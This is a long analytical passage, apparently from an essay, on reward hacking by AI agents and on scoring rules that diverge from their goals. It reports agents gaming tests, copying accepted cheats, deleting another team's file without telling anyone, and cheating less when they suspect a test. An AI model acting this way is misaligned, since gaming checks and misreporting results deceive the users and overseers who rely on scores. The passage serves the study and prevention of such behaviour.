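One flaw was that the same sources appeared in both the training data and the visible test. Suppose an agent has to predict household electricity bills. Part of each bill depends on features in the table, such as floor area, and part on habits that the table does not record. For a household $e$ with features $x$, the bill is

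$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $b_e$ is the effect of the habits. An honest model can learn $\beta$. But an agent can also average the household's known bills, which captures $b_e$ too. This works well until the hidden test asks about households that the agent has never seen.

In another task, the visible test contained near-copies of training examples, so the agent could copy the answers from the training data. In the remaining task, every answer was set by a coin flip, so the best an honest agent could do was report that there was nothing to learn.

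Seven agents produced 1,258 runs, and two language models judged the final solutions. They classified 57.1% as reward hacking, on average. The rate was 82.5% for the repeated sources, 72.5% for the near-copies and only 16.3% for the coin flips. Half the runs included a warning in the prompt against leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources and other shortcuts:

| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
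|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the average by 6.2 points, or by about three points if GPT-5.4 is excluded. Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, so its low overall rate is not a sign of honesty. In the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

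"Reward hacking" is a harsh term for some of the runs without the warning. The instructions forbade agents to use the visible test answers directly, but averaging a household's training bills does not break that rule, and it is good practice if the model will later be used on the same households. The 54.0% figure is stronger evidence of reward hacking, because those agents had been told what to avoid.

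Prasad and colleagues also found that agents usually noticed the problem. Another judge read the runs that both judges had marked as reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of these runs, and Kimi did in about half. However, awareness could mean either naming the shortcut or questioning it, and DeepSeek described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its runs. The agents therefore often knew what they were doing but did not necessarily consider it invalid. Asking them to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made little difference. The rates were 55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it.

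A prompt almost eliminated exploitation in AgentPressureBench but barely reduced it in BAITBENCH, and the reason is unclear. The ban in AgentPressureBench covered one file and left little to interpret, whereas BAITBENCH's warning required agents to apply a principle to data they had to analyse themselves. The severe prompt in Dreadnode's security tests, which prevented most of the cheating, also listed specific forbidden actions. However, the AgentPressureBench result comes from 12 runs per prompt, and BAITBENCH's from about 630.

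### Long programs

Copied answers are easy to recognise in code, but an agent writing a long program can pass the visible tests without doing anything that looks like cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 programming tasks of widely varying size. The reference solution for a small tool that reads a data format has about 1,500 lines, while the one for the core of an operating system has 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, one visible test joined two tables and another grouped results, while a hidden test might do both in a single query. The written specification required such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

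Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. In the most blatant case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that matched test inputs to memorised answers.

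Zhao and colleagues are wrong to treat the whole gap as reward hacking, because an honest programmer who writes each feature correctly but makes mistakes in how the features work together would produce the same gap. This could explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but exploited more in AgentPressureBench. SpecBench counts failures, which are less common among better programmers, while AgentPressureBench counts uses of a shortcut, which better programmers may find sooner. The cause hardly matters to a user who sees only the visible tests, because the software is worse than it looks in both cases.

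### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

These agents mostly worked alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put agents into teams to see whether exploitation spreads. Vaid preregistered the study's 17 experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each before running it.

Every programming problem had a visible test that required a wrong answer, such as 8 from a function that should return 7. Correct code therefore failed, and an agent that passed had almost certainly cheated, for example by returning 8 for the tested input. The instructions forbade this and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

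Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then planted cheats in the record to control what agents saw. Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% when it could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Luna's starting rate was probably so high because agents were told in their instructions that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, adding that sentence alone raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all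 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But copying remained common, and 59 of 172 agents cheated even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the faulty test, so agents probably get a method from the record as well as permission. Warnings from an honest teammate were also less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unmarked, and 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

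In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no marks showing whether it had been accepted, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network posted no warnings. On the other problem, used in a third of the sessions, no other agent cheated. Evidently an exploit does not spread through every network, but two problems are too few to show why.

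Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true, and the checker accepted the proof. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

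Such incidents may make the influence of seeing other agents cheat look stronger than it is, because the agents that join in may already have been inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about agents that shared exploits on a message board, which they were unlikely to find unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw an example of cheating.

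### What this implies for people

Vaid's experiments had no human participants, so the link to human competitors rests on older research on social norms, which found that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have. This suggests that more teams will use an exploit once organisers have visibly accepted it. CARLA's organisers said that participants had learned over time to stop their cars early, but at least one team, from Tübingen, discovered this independently by working out the best stopping point from the scoring formula.

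The 94% figure does not carry over to people. Language models readily adopt solutions they see, and Vaid's agents had no reputation to lose. They could also read their teammates' code, whereas rival teams have a reason to keep a useful trick secret until the contest ends. Vaid's agents also broke an explicit rule, which parking early on the CARLA leaderboard did not.

### Are planted shortcuts a fair test?

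Shortcuts that researchers plant may be easier to find than flaws that nobody intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used shortcuts closer to those in ordinary work than BAITBENCH did, such as a leftover index file that contained the answers. Its exploit rates were much lower, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its 13 models were older, which may account for some of the difference. The incentive to use the shortcut was also weaker, because an honest agent could get full marks and the shortcut saved only effort. In BAITBENCH, the shortcut raised the visible score above anything that honest work could reach.

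Models can also cheat at high rates when no bait has been planted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the coding benchmark MirrorCode. Among other things, it tried to extract the grading rubric from the testing software.

The judges could also be wrong, since most of them are language models. In AgentPressureBench, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 197 of 214 rounds. It missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly flagged two, so the true rate of exploitation is probably somewhat higher than 30%. BAITBENCH's two judges came from the same families as some of the agents they judged, but a judge from an unrelated family gave a similar overall rate, 59.5%. The judges agreed less about the coin-flip task,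 where one found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found a model judge highly effective in clear cases. On its short programming problems, held-out tests caught little that the judge had missed.

### Lower rates in December 2026

Most of the models in these experiments have successors, and some of them cheat much less. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward-hacking score for 20 models, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

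| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. The improvement does not extend to every recent model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out in November, still cheated in nearly a fifth of its runs.

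Comparing 0.8% with BAITBENCH's 57.1% would exaggerate the progress, because the tests measure different things. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. This is a harmful way to reach a goal, but it has little to do with a gap between a visible and a hidden score. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot judge how tempting the shortcuts are.

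The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's runs and 4.1% of Gray Swan's, but roughly 30% of the time on a benchmark that peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% on the same benchmark.

A low cheating rate may also depend on whether the model believes it is being tested. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it does not show that Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a Terminal-Bench 4.0 programming task with a real scoring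 flaw, and raised the target to make honest success harder, the model exploited the flaw.

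## How the mismatches were found, and why late

Researchers who keep a hidden score can see a mismatch as soon as they compare the two numbers. In the seven benchmarks and contests, somebody had to notice it by other means:

| Case | Reported score | True objective | Who noticed | What gave it away | From first use to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Points for hitting targets | Finishing the race | OpenAI, which ran the benchmark | The trained boat went round in circles | Start unknown; failure published December 2016 |
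| AI Village, August 2025 | Finished games, as the agents claimed them | Games really finished | The organisers | The agents' screens contradicted their claims | 10 days to the organisers' recount |
| NetHack Challenge | Median in-game score, after a tie on wins | Winning the game | The organisers, partly in advance | Records of where characters went and how games ended | Not corrected; BALROG dropped the score three years later |
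| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | Route completed times penalty factor | Arriving safely | Competing teams | The scoring formula | At least 19 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks whose tests all pass | Code that maintainers would merge | METR | Maintainers refused changes that had passed | Not corrected; OpenAI dropped it after 18 months for other reasons |
| Cybench | Correct flags | Solving the challenge | Outside auditors | Transcripts of the runs | Not corrected; auditors proposed a clean-solve rate in July 2026 |
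| ARC-AGI-3 | Levels completed | Learning efficiently | The organisers | Near-random agents finished the most levels | Official score used efficiency from the start; baseline revised a month after launch |

ARC-AGI-3 runs the other way from the rest, since its designers had rejected the level count before they opened the benchmark.

Only CARLA's case has a clear beginning and end. CARLA (2023) was inviting entries to version 2.0 in August 2023, and the corrected rule took effect in March 2025. The team that won the 2024 contest described early stopping in a June 2024 report, so nearly half of the delay came after that report was public.

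### What each method can find

| Method | What it exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Watching behaviour | The circling boat | Working code that maintainers would refuse |
| Splitting a composite score | A winning car that completed 18% of its route | False wins in the AI Village, where the score was a single count |
| Analysing the formula | The gain from parking early | Flags copied from walkthroughs |
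| Reading transcripts | Those copied flags | Poor code by an agent that took no shortcut |
| Rescoring on held-out checks | Copied answers in AgentPressureBench | Early parking, which also raised scores on CARLA's secret routes |
| Asking users | Code unfit to merge | A good fix that the agent had copied |

Watching works best when a person can recognise failure at a glance, as with a boat on fire in a lagoon, and it gets harder as the number of games grows. The NetHack organisers had up to 12,288 games from each finalist, so they compiled statistics instead. In the records that Hambro and colleagues published, 46% of the games by RAPH, the best neural entrant, ended with the agent quitting. A high quit rate alone does not prove early stopping. The overall winner, AutoAscend, also quit 34% of its games, and the organisers did not name it among the agents that stopped early. They also relied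 on the shape of the score distribution.

Splitting a score into its parts takes little work if the parts are available, as they were on CARLA. Renz and colleagues list the route completion and penalty factor even of a rival called "greatone", whose method they did not know. But the parts alone don't show why a car got its score, since low completion can also mean that the car got stuck.

The formula was also public, and analysing it requires no runs, though the analyst needs a realistic guess at how good the entrants are. Parking raises a CARLA score only for bad drivers, so an organiser who imagined competent ones would have found nothing wrong. In CoastRunners, an analyst could tell from the scoring rule that finishing earns no points, but not that three targets in a lagoon reappear fast enough to earn more points than the whole course.

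Transcripts are the best evidence of how an agent got its answer, but they are long. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their average transcript had about 111. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science questions, found that AI judges were unreliable in chemistry, where the questions were close to the limit of the judges' own ability, and that they mostly erred by missing shortcuts. Before calibration, the study's audit also made the opposite error, flagging 75.5% of answers to knowledge questions, where recalling the answer is the intended method.

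An audit can also leave a ranking intact. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reviewed all 2,912 runs by 14 models and set eight scores to zero, but no model changed rank. The benchmark checks submissions on a separate offline machine with hidden inputs, which probably helped, though the paper notes that finding no attempts at cheating does not prove there were none.

Researchers can add held-out tests after solutions have been scored. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests for each solution that passed a coding benchmark, to find a requirement the solution violates. It refuted about a third of the passes. On one benchmark, DeepSWE, it refuted 1,240 of 2,848 passes, which lowered the overall success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. New tests still reveal little about style or readability, which METR needed maintainers to judge.

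Maintainers see only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. In METR's smaller 2025 study, the agent found the original human fix on GitHub in several runs, which METR removed after checking them. A maintainer shown only the code might well have approved it.

Since the methods miss different problems, combining them should catch more. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 108 professional tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They reran the benchmark's grader on the saved work, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's final claim with the result, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks, and many of the flagged tasks failed just one. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes cleared all four, and unstable results were the main reason for failure. But these checks don't test the scoring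 rule itself, so a car that reliably parked after 2 km and reported doing so could clear all four.

Someone also has to decide to check a score, and often does so because a number doesn't fit, so slow inflation is easier to miss than a sudden jump. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do hour-long programming tasks about half the time, but METR's trial with experienced developers found that AI tools slowed them down on tasks of similar length. METR began comparing tests with manual review partly to explain this discrepancy. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that a hacking agent's success rate nearly doubled, from 12.59% to 24.07%, in a version called D-CIPHER-WEB. The researchers read the logs to find out why and counted 71 attempts at cheating, 63 of which copied the flag from an outside source.

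### Why a proxy looks good until somebody optimises it

The human CoastRunners players scored well and finished their races, so their records gave no reason to doubt the score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this situation. The definition starts with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the base policy as the behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the reward.

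A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward $R$ than the base policy does:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R),$$

where $J$ is the average reward. This sets a threshold. An optimised agent that does only moderately well is not reward hacking as long as it beats ordinary behaviour.

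In one test, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human-like drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is short journeys. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter journeys. But cars trained on speed alone learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

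A boat race with invented numbers shows how a high correlation can be worthless:

| What the boat is doing | Points per minute | Progress per minute | Ordinary players' time | Optimised agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing along the course | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 9% | 0% |
| Circling in a lagoon | 11 | 0 | 1% | 100% |

Ordinary players average 9.11 points and 9 units of progress a minute, and the correlation between points and progress is 0.93. The agent gets 11 points a minute, about 21% more, and makes no progress. If the players had never entered the lagoon, the correlation would have been 1, and the agent would still have done the same thing. Collecting more records of ordinary play would not have helped.

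Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far the true reward can fall. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ be the agent's gains over the base policy in the two rewards, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, then

$$g_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

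The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy, and it becomes very large when the agent spends its time on things that ordinary players rarely do. For the circling boat it is 99, and the formula allows progress to fall by up to 9.5 units; it actually falls by 9. For an agent that races 91% of the time, is stuck for 7% and circles for 2%, $\chi^2$ is only about 0.015, and the formula guarantees a small improvement. A good correlation therefore protects progress only when behaviour changes little, and a contest encourages large changes.

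CoastRunners fits the definition if human play is the base policy. CARLA also fits if the goal is distance, since a car that parks early covers less of the route than it would if it kept driving. METR's result does not fit, because when an agent writes working but untidy code, its performance on the real goal lags behind its score but does not fall below that of an ordinary agent.

### A score that rises while the goal falls

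In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a fall in language models. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Since human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of the small models and checked the results with the gold one.

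Both scores rose at first. After a certain point the gold score fell, while the proxy score went on rising. One way to optimise is to have the model write $n$ answers and let the proxy pick the best. With this method, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a different formula that also rose and fell.

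Somebody who saw only the proxy score could not have known that the gold score had peaked. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing. Gao and colleagues point out that simple random error that follows a bell curve cannot explain the falling gold score, because with such error in the proxy the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly. Some other form of Goodhart's law, or a less regular kind of error, must have been involved.

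Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and explained some of its limits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model. Their own contribution concerns the amount of data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

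$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation has no reliable signal left to exploit. More data helps only slowly, because doubling the gain means multiplying $\log M$ by four. A developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment with a large reward model as the true objective. When optimisation was unrestrained, the score from that model fell from 16.4 to 9.2, well below where training had started. They did not train directly on the large model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too, so it was only a better proxy for the goal. These results show that a rising score is no evidence of continued progress towards the goal. They do not predict when a contest will go wrong, because contest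 scores are usually fixed formulas rather than trained models.

### Other causes of delay

When every entrant scores zero on the goal, there is no ranking by the goal to compare with the ranking by the proxy. Such ties are documented in the NetHack Challenge and the AI Village, but the claim that they hid a mismatch is an inference. It is a weak inference for NetHack, because the organisers already knew that some experts win with a deliberately low score.

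Announcements often give only the headline number. CARLA's announcement of the 2024 winner left out the route completion, and Anthropic reported its Cybench results without an audit of the transcripts. These omissions are documented, but it is an inference that they delayed the discovery of the mismatches. In CARLA's case the effect may have been small, since rivals could see the route completion anyway.

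Secret test data had a more mixed effect. It made the flaw harder to exploit because, according to Renz and colleagues, the ideal stopping distance was hard to calculate without seeing the routes. It probably also kept outsiders from replaying the drives and seeing cars park, but no source confirms this. Entrants could partly get around the secrecy by submitting different versions and comparing the scores, as Renz and colleagues did with four stopping distances. CARLA currently allows 20 submissions a month.

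An entrant who finds a flaw also has a reason to use it before telling anyone, since announcing it would help rivals. Zimmerlin and colleagues write that participants had to stop early to remain competitive. Both leading teams explained their stopping rules publicly after the contest, but it is unknown whether any team kept quiet until then to protect its advantage.

### Who found the flaw first

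CARLA is the only one of the seven cases in which competitors published the flaw first. They had a strong motive to study the formula but could not change it. The two leading teams may not have discovered the flaw independently, since Renz was also affiliated with the University of Tübingen, and Zimmerlin and colleagues thank her for a "useful exchange".

Organisers found the problem themselves in CoastRunners, the AI Village and ARC-AGI-3. They had the records and could act on them, which may be why the AI Village's recount took days and ARC-AGI-3's revised baseline took weeks. With SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, outsiders measured the gap between the score and the real goal, and could only publish what they found. METR had to recruit maintainers by cold email and pay them by the hour.

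The NetHack Challenge falls in between. Its organisers published the mismatch, but several teams had already built their strategies around it.

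## Choosing and checking a metric

The obvious way to avoid a mismatch is to rank entrants by the true objective, but this fails when success is very rare. Suppose a NetHack agent wins one game in 100,000. Each submission in the test phase of the 2021 contest played 4,096 games, and the chance of at least one win in that many is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{4096}\approx 0.04.$$

An agent that wins about one game in 100,000 would need about 300,000 games for a 95% chance of at least one win, and a reliable ranking would take more. If a rival wins twice as often and each agent plays 4,096 games, there is about an 88% chance that neither wins a game. The better agent comes first about 8% of the time and the worse one about 4%, so even when wins decide the order, the worse agent ranks first about one time in three.

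Organisers can do this calculation before a contest opens. If the best plausible entrant succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, $np$ should be at least 3, which gives about a 95% chance of one or more successes. In the NetHack example, $np$ is 0.04. With a value that low, organisers need a proxy to separate the entrants, and the entrants will then optimise the proxy.

### Tie-breaks and milestones

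Ranking by the goal first, with a proxy as the tie-break, ensures that an agent that achieves the goal places above one that only scores well on the proxy. But when no agent achieves the goal, as in the NetHack Challenge, the tie-break determines the whole ranking, so organisers should test it as carefully as if it were the only metric. A lucky win can also put a weaker agent first. Organisers could rank by wins only when the lead in wins is too large to be luck, but they would then use the tie-break more often.

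Milestones give organisers more to measure. Suppose a win requires five stages in order, and an agent that has completed one stage has a fixed chance of completing the next. With invented chances of 10% and 20%, two agents would complete these numbers of stages in 4,096 games, on average:

| Stage | Agent with a 10% chance per stage | Agent with a 20% chance per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 819 |
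| 2 | 41 | 164 |
| 3 | 4 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 (a win) | 0.04 | 1.3 |

The last row barely separates the agents, while the first three leave no doubt about which is better.

Completed runs are a good source of milestones because they show which steps a winner has to take. Each milestone should earn credit only once, so that an agent can't collect it repeatedly, as happened with the targets in the CoastRunners lagoon. But this method requires some completed runs, and it can penalise an agent that finds a new route to the goal. A milestone that indicated strength in human players may also not indicate it in agents, as with BALROG's credit for reaching deep levels.

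### Missing and unfinished tasks

An entrant's average score over tasks can rise when the entrant leaves some out. *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* (Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this could matter in medical imaging, using results from 50 tasks in the 2015 contests of MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference. Programs had to mark out structures in images, and the researchers scored each result by its overlap with a reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

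They took one algorithm at a time, deleted its results with an overlap below 0.5, and reranked all the algorithms by average overlap. Of the 396 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first. In four of the 50 tasks, every entrant could have won this way. Deleting only the worst 5% of results would have put 11% of the non-winners first.

Suppose a program scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on five scans, and a rival scores 0.8 on all five:

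| What the program's builders submit | Average if organisers ignore missing scans | Average if a missing scan scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All five scans | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The four best | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The rival's average is 0.80, so withholding one scan wins the contest under the first rule and lowers the score under the second.

Reinke and colleagues found that 17% of the 445 algorithms lacked results for some test cases, but this could have innocent causes and does not show that anyone cheated. They also used the reference outlines, which entrants did not have, to decide what to delete. They argue that people would notice an overlap below 0.5 by eye, which is plausible, but picking out exactly the worst 5% would be harder. Organisers both explained how they handled missing cases and penalised them in only a third of MICCAI tasks. A companion study, *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis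 competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018), found no information on missing data for 82% of tasks.

The remedy is to give a missing case the worst possible value. Some measures, such as the distance between two outlines, have no worst value, so the entrant can be ranked last for that case instead.

Scoring a declined case as zero encourages programs to guess, which is a problem if the true objective includes declining cases they are likely to get wrong. A doctor, for example, may prefer a program that declines a difficult scan to one that draws a wrong outline. Organisers who care about this need to score refusals separately. Similarly, cybersecurity benchmarks could give credit for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable.

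Giving zero to unfinished tasks would also have ended early parking on the CARLA leaderboard at once. But the Tübingen team's car had an expected score of about 0.02 out of 100 if it drove to the finish, so luck would probably have determined the ranking.

### Publishing the parts of a score

When a score combines several measurements, publishing each one lets outsiders check that the combination works as intended. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, describe a contest for agents that handle the maintenance of industrial equipment. Teams entered a planning track and an execution track, and each track's score was

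$$C = 0.6\,S_{\text{public}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{hidden}} + 0.1\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a measure called semantic match. The organisers meant $\tau$ to carry 10% of the weight. But the other two scores ran from 0 to 100 while $\tau$ ran from 0 to 1, so it never added more than 0.05 points.

The winning team finished with 57.00 points and the runner-up with 56.78. They would have swapped places if $\tau$ had been on the same scale as the other scores, or if the two tracks had been weighted equally instead of 60% for execution and 40% for planning. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales for $\tau$, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. The scale error is a real fault, but a lead of 0.2 points was already close to a tie.

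Anyone with the separate figures could have seen that $\tau$ had almost no effect. The figures were in the organisers' ranking spreadsheet, and the analysis came after the contest. However, publishing separate figures lets entrants advertise whichever one makes them look best. During a contest, it also gives entrants more feedback to tune against, so organisers may want to hold some figures back until the end.

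### Could an entrant gain by doing less?

Before a contest opens, organisers can test a scoring rule by altering trial runs from a few agents and scoring them again. They can cut each run short at several points, remove its worst tasks and repeat its easiest ones. If an altered run scores higher than the original, the rule has a flaw that entrants will probably find. This check would have exposed early parking in CARLA and the missing scans in medical imaging. Repeating easy tasks would have exposed the lagoon loophole in CoastRunners and the way the C-compiler agent raised its share of passing tests by adding easy ones.

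The trial agents have to be as weak as the real entrants, because parking early doesn't help a good driver, so a test with only good drivers would miss the flaw. Stopping sometimes should earn a higher score, such as when a car's brakes are failing.

Altering runs in this way won't reveal faults in the scoring software. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find these faults, using a coding agent that looks for ways to score highly without doing the task. In an audit of ten popular benchmarks, reported in May 2026, BenchJack found 219 flaws. It reached nearly full marks on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

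They then had another agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of repair reduced the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. The four had features such as a strong separation between the agent and the scorer, which is hard to add later. The researchers also provide a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers.

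A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and others may exist. A benchmark with a secure scorer can also still be invalid. SWE-bench Pro was one of the four repairable benchmarks, but OpenAI later found that many of its tasks were broken.

### Hidden data and the Ladder

Organisers can also withhold information from entrants, usually the answers to the test data. In its Photo Quality Prediction contest, Kaggle gave entrants 12,000 test items without the answers. It used 3,600 for a public leaderboard, which it updated during the contest, and the other 8,400 for a private leaderboard, which decided the final ranking.

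Each public score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random yes-or-no answers to 4,000 hidden questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. By a rough calculation, the combined answers would score about 61% on the public leaderboard and 50% on new questions. Ordinary tuning against the public score can inflate it in the same way, even when no one intends to cheat.

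Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that releases less information. The organisers choose a step size, and the leaderboard then works as follows:

1. It publishes the error rate of an entrant's first submission, rounded to the nearest step.
2. It measures the error of each later submission without publishing it.
3. If the new error is lower than the entrant's published best by more than one step, it publishes the new error, again rounded.
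4. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

With a step of 0.01, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured error | Error needed to improve | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | none | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.296 | below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.284 | below 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.277 | below 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.266 | below 0.27 | 0.27 |

The entrant never learns whether submission 2 was slightly better or much worse than submission 1. The total feedback is also limited, because the published error can fall on only about 100 occasions, however many submissions the entrant makes.

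With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden answers, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For the Ladder, Blum and Hardt prove an upper bound that grows as

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the ordinary leaderboard's figure ten times as large. With 4,000 hidden answers, the Ladder's bound rises by only about 11%. But the bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of hidden answers, so halving it takes about eight times as many. The randomised version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) needs less than six times as many.

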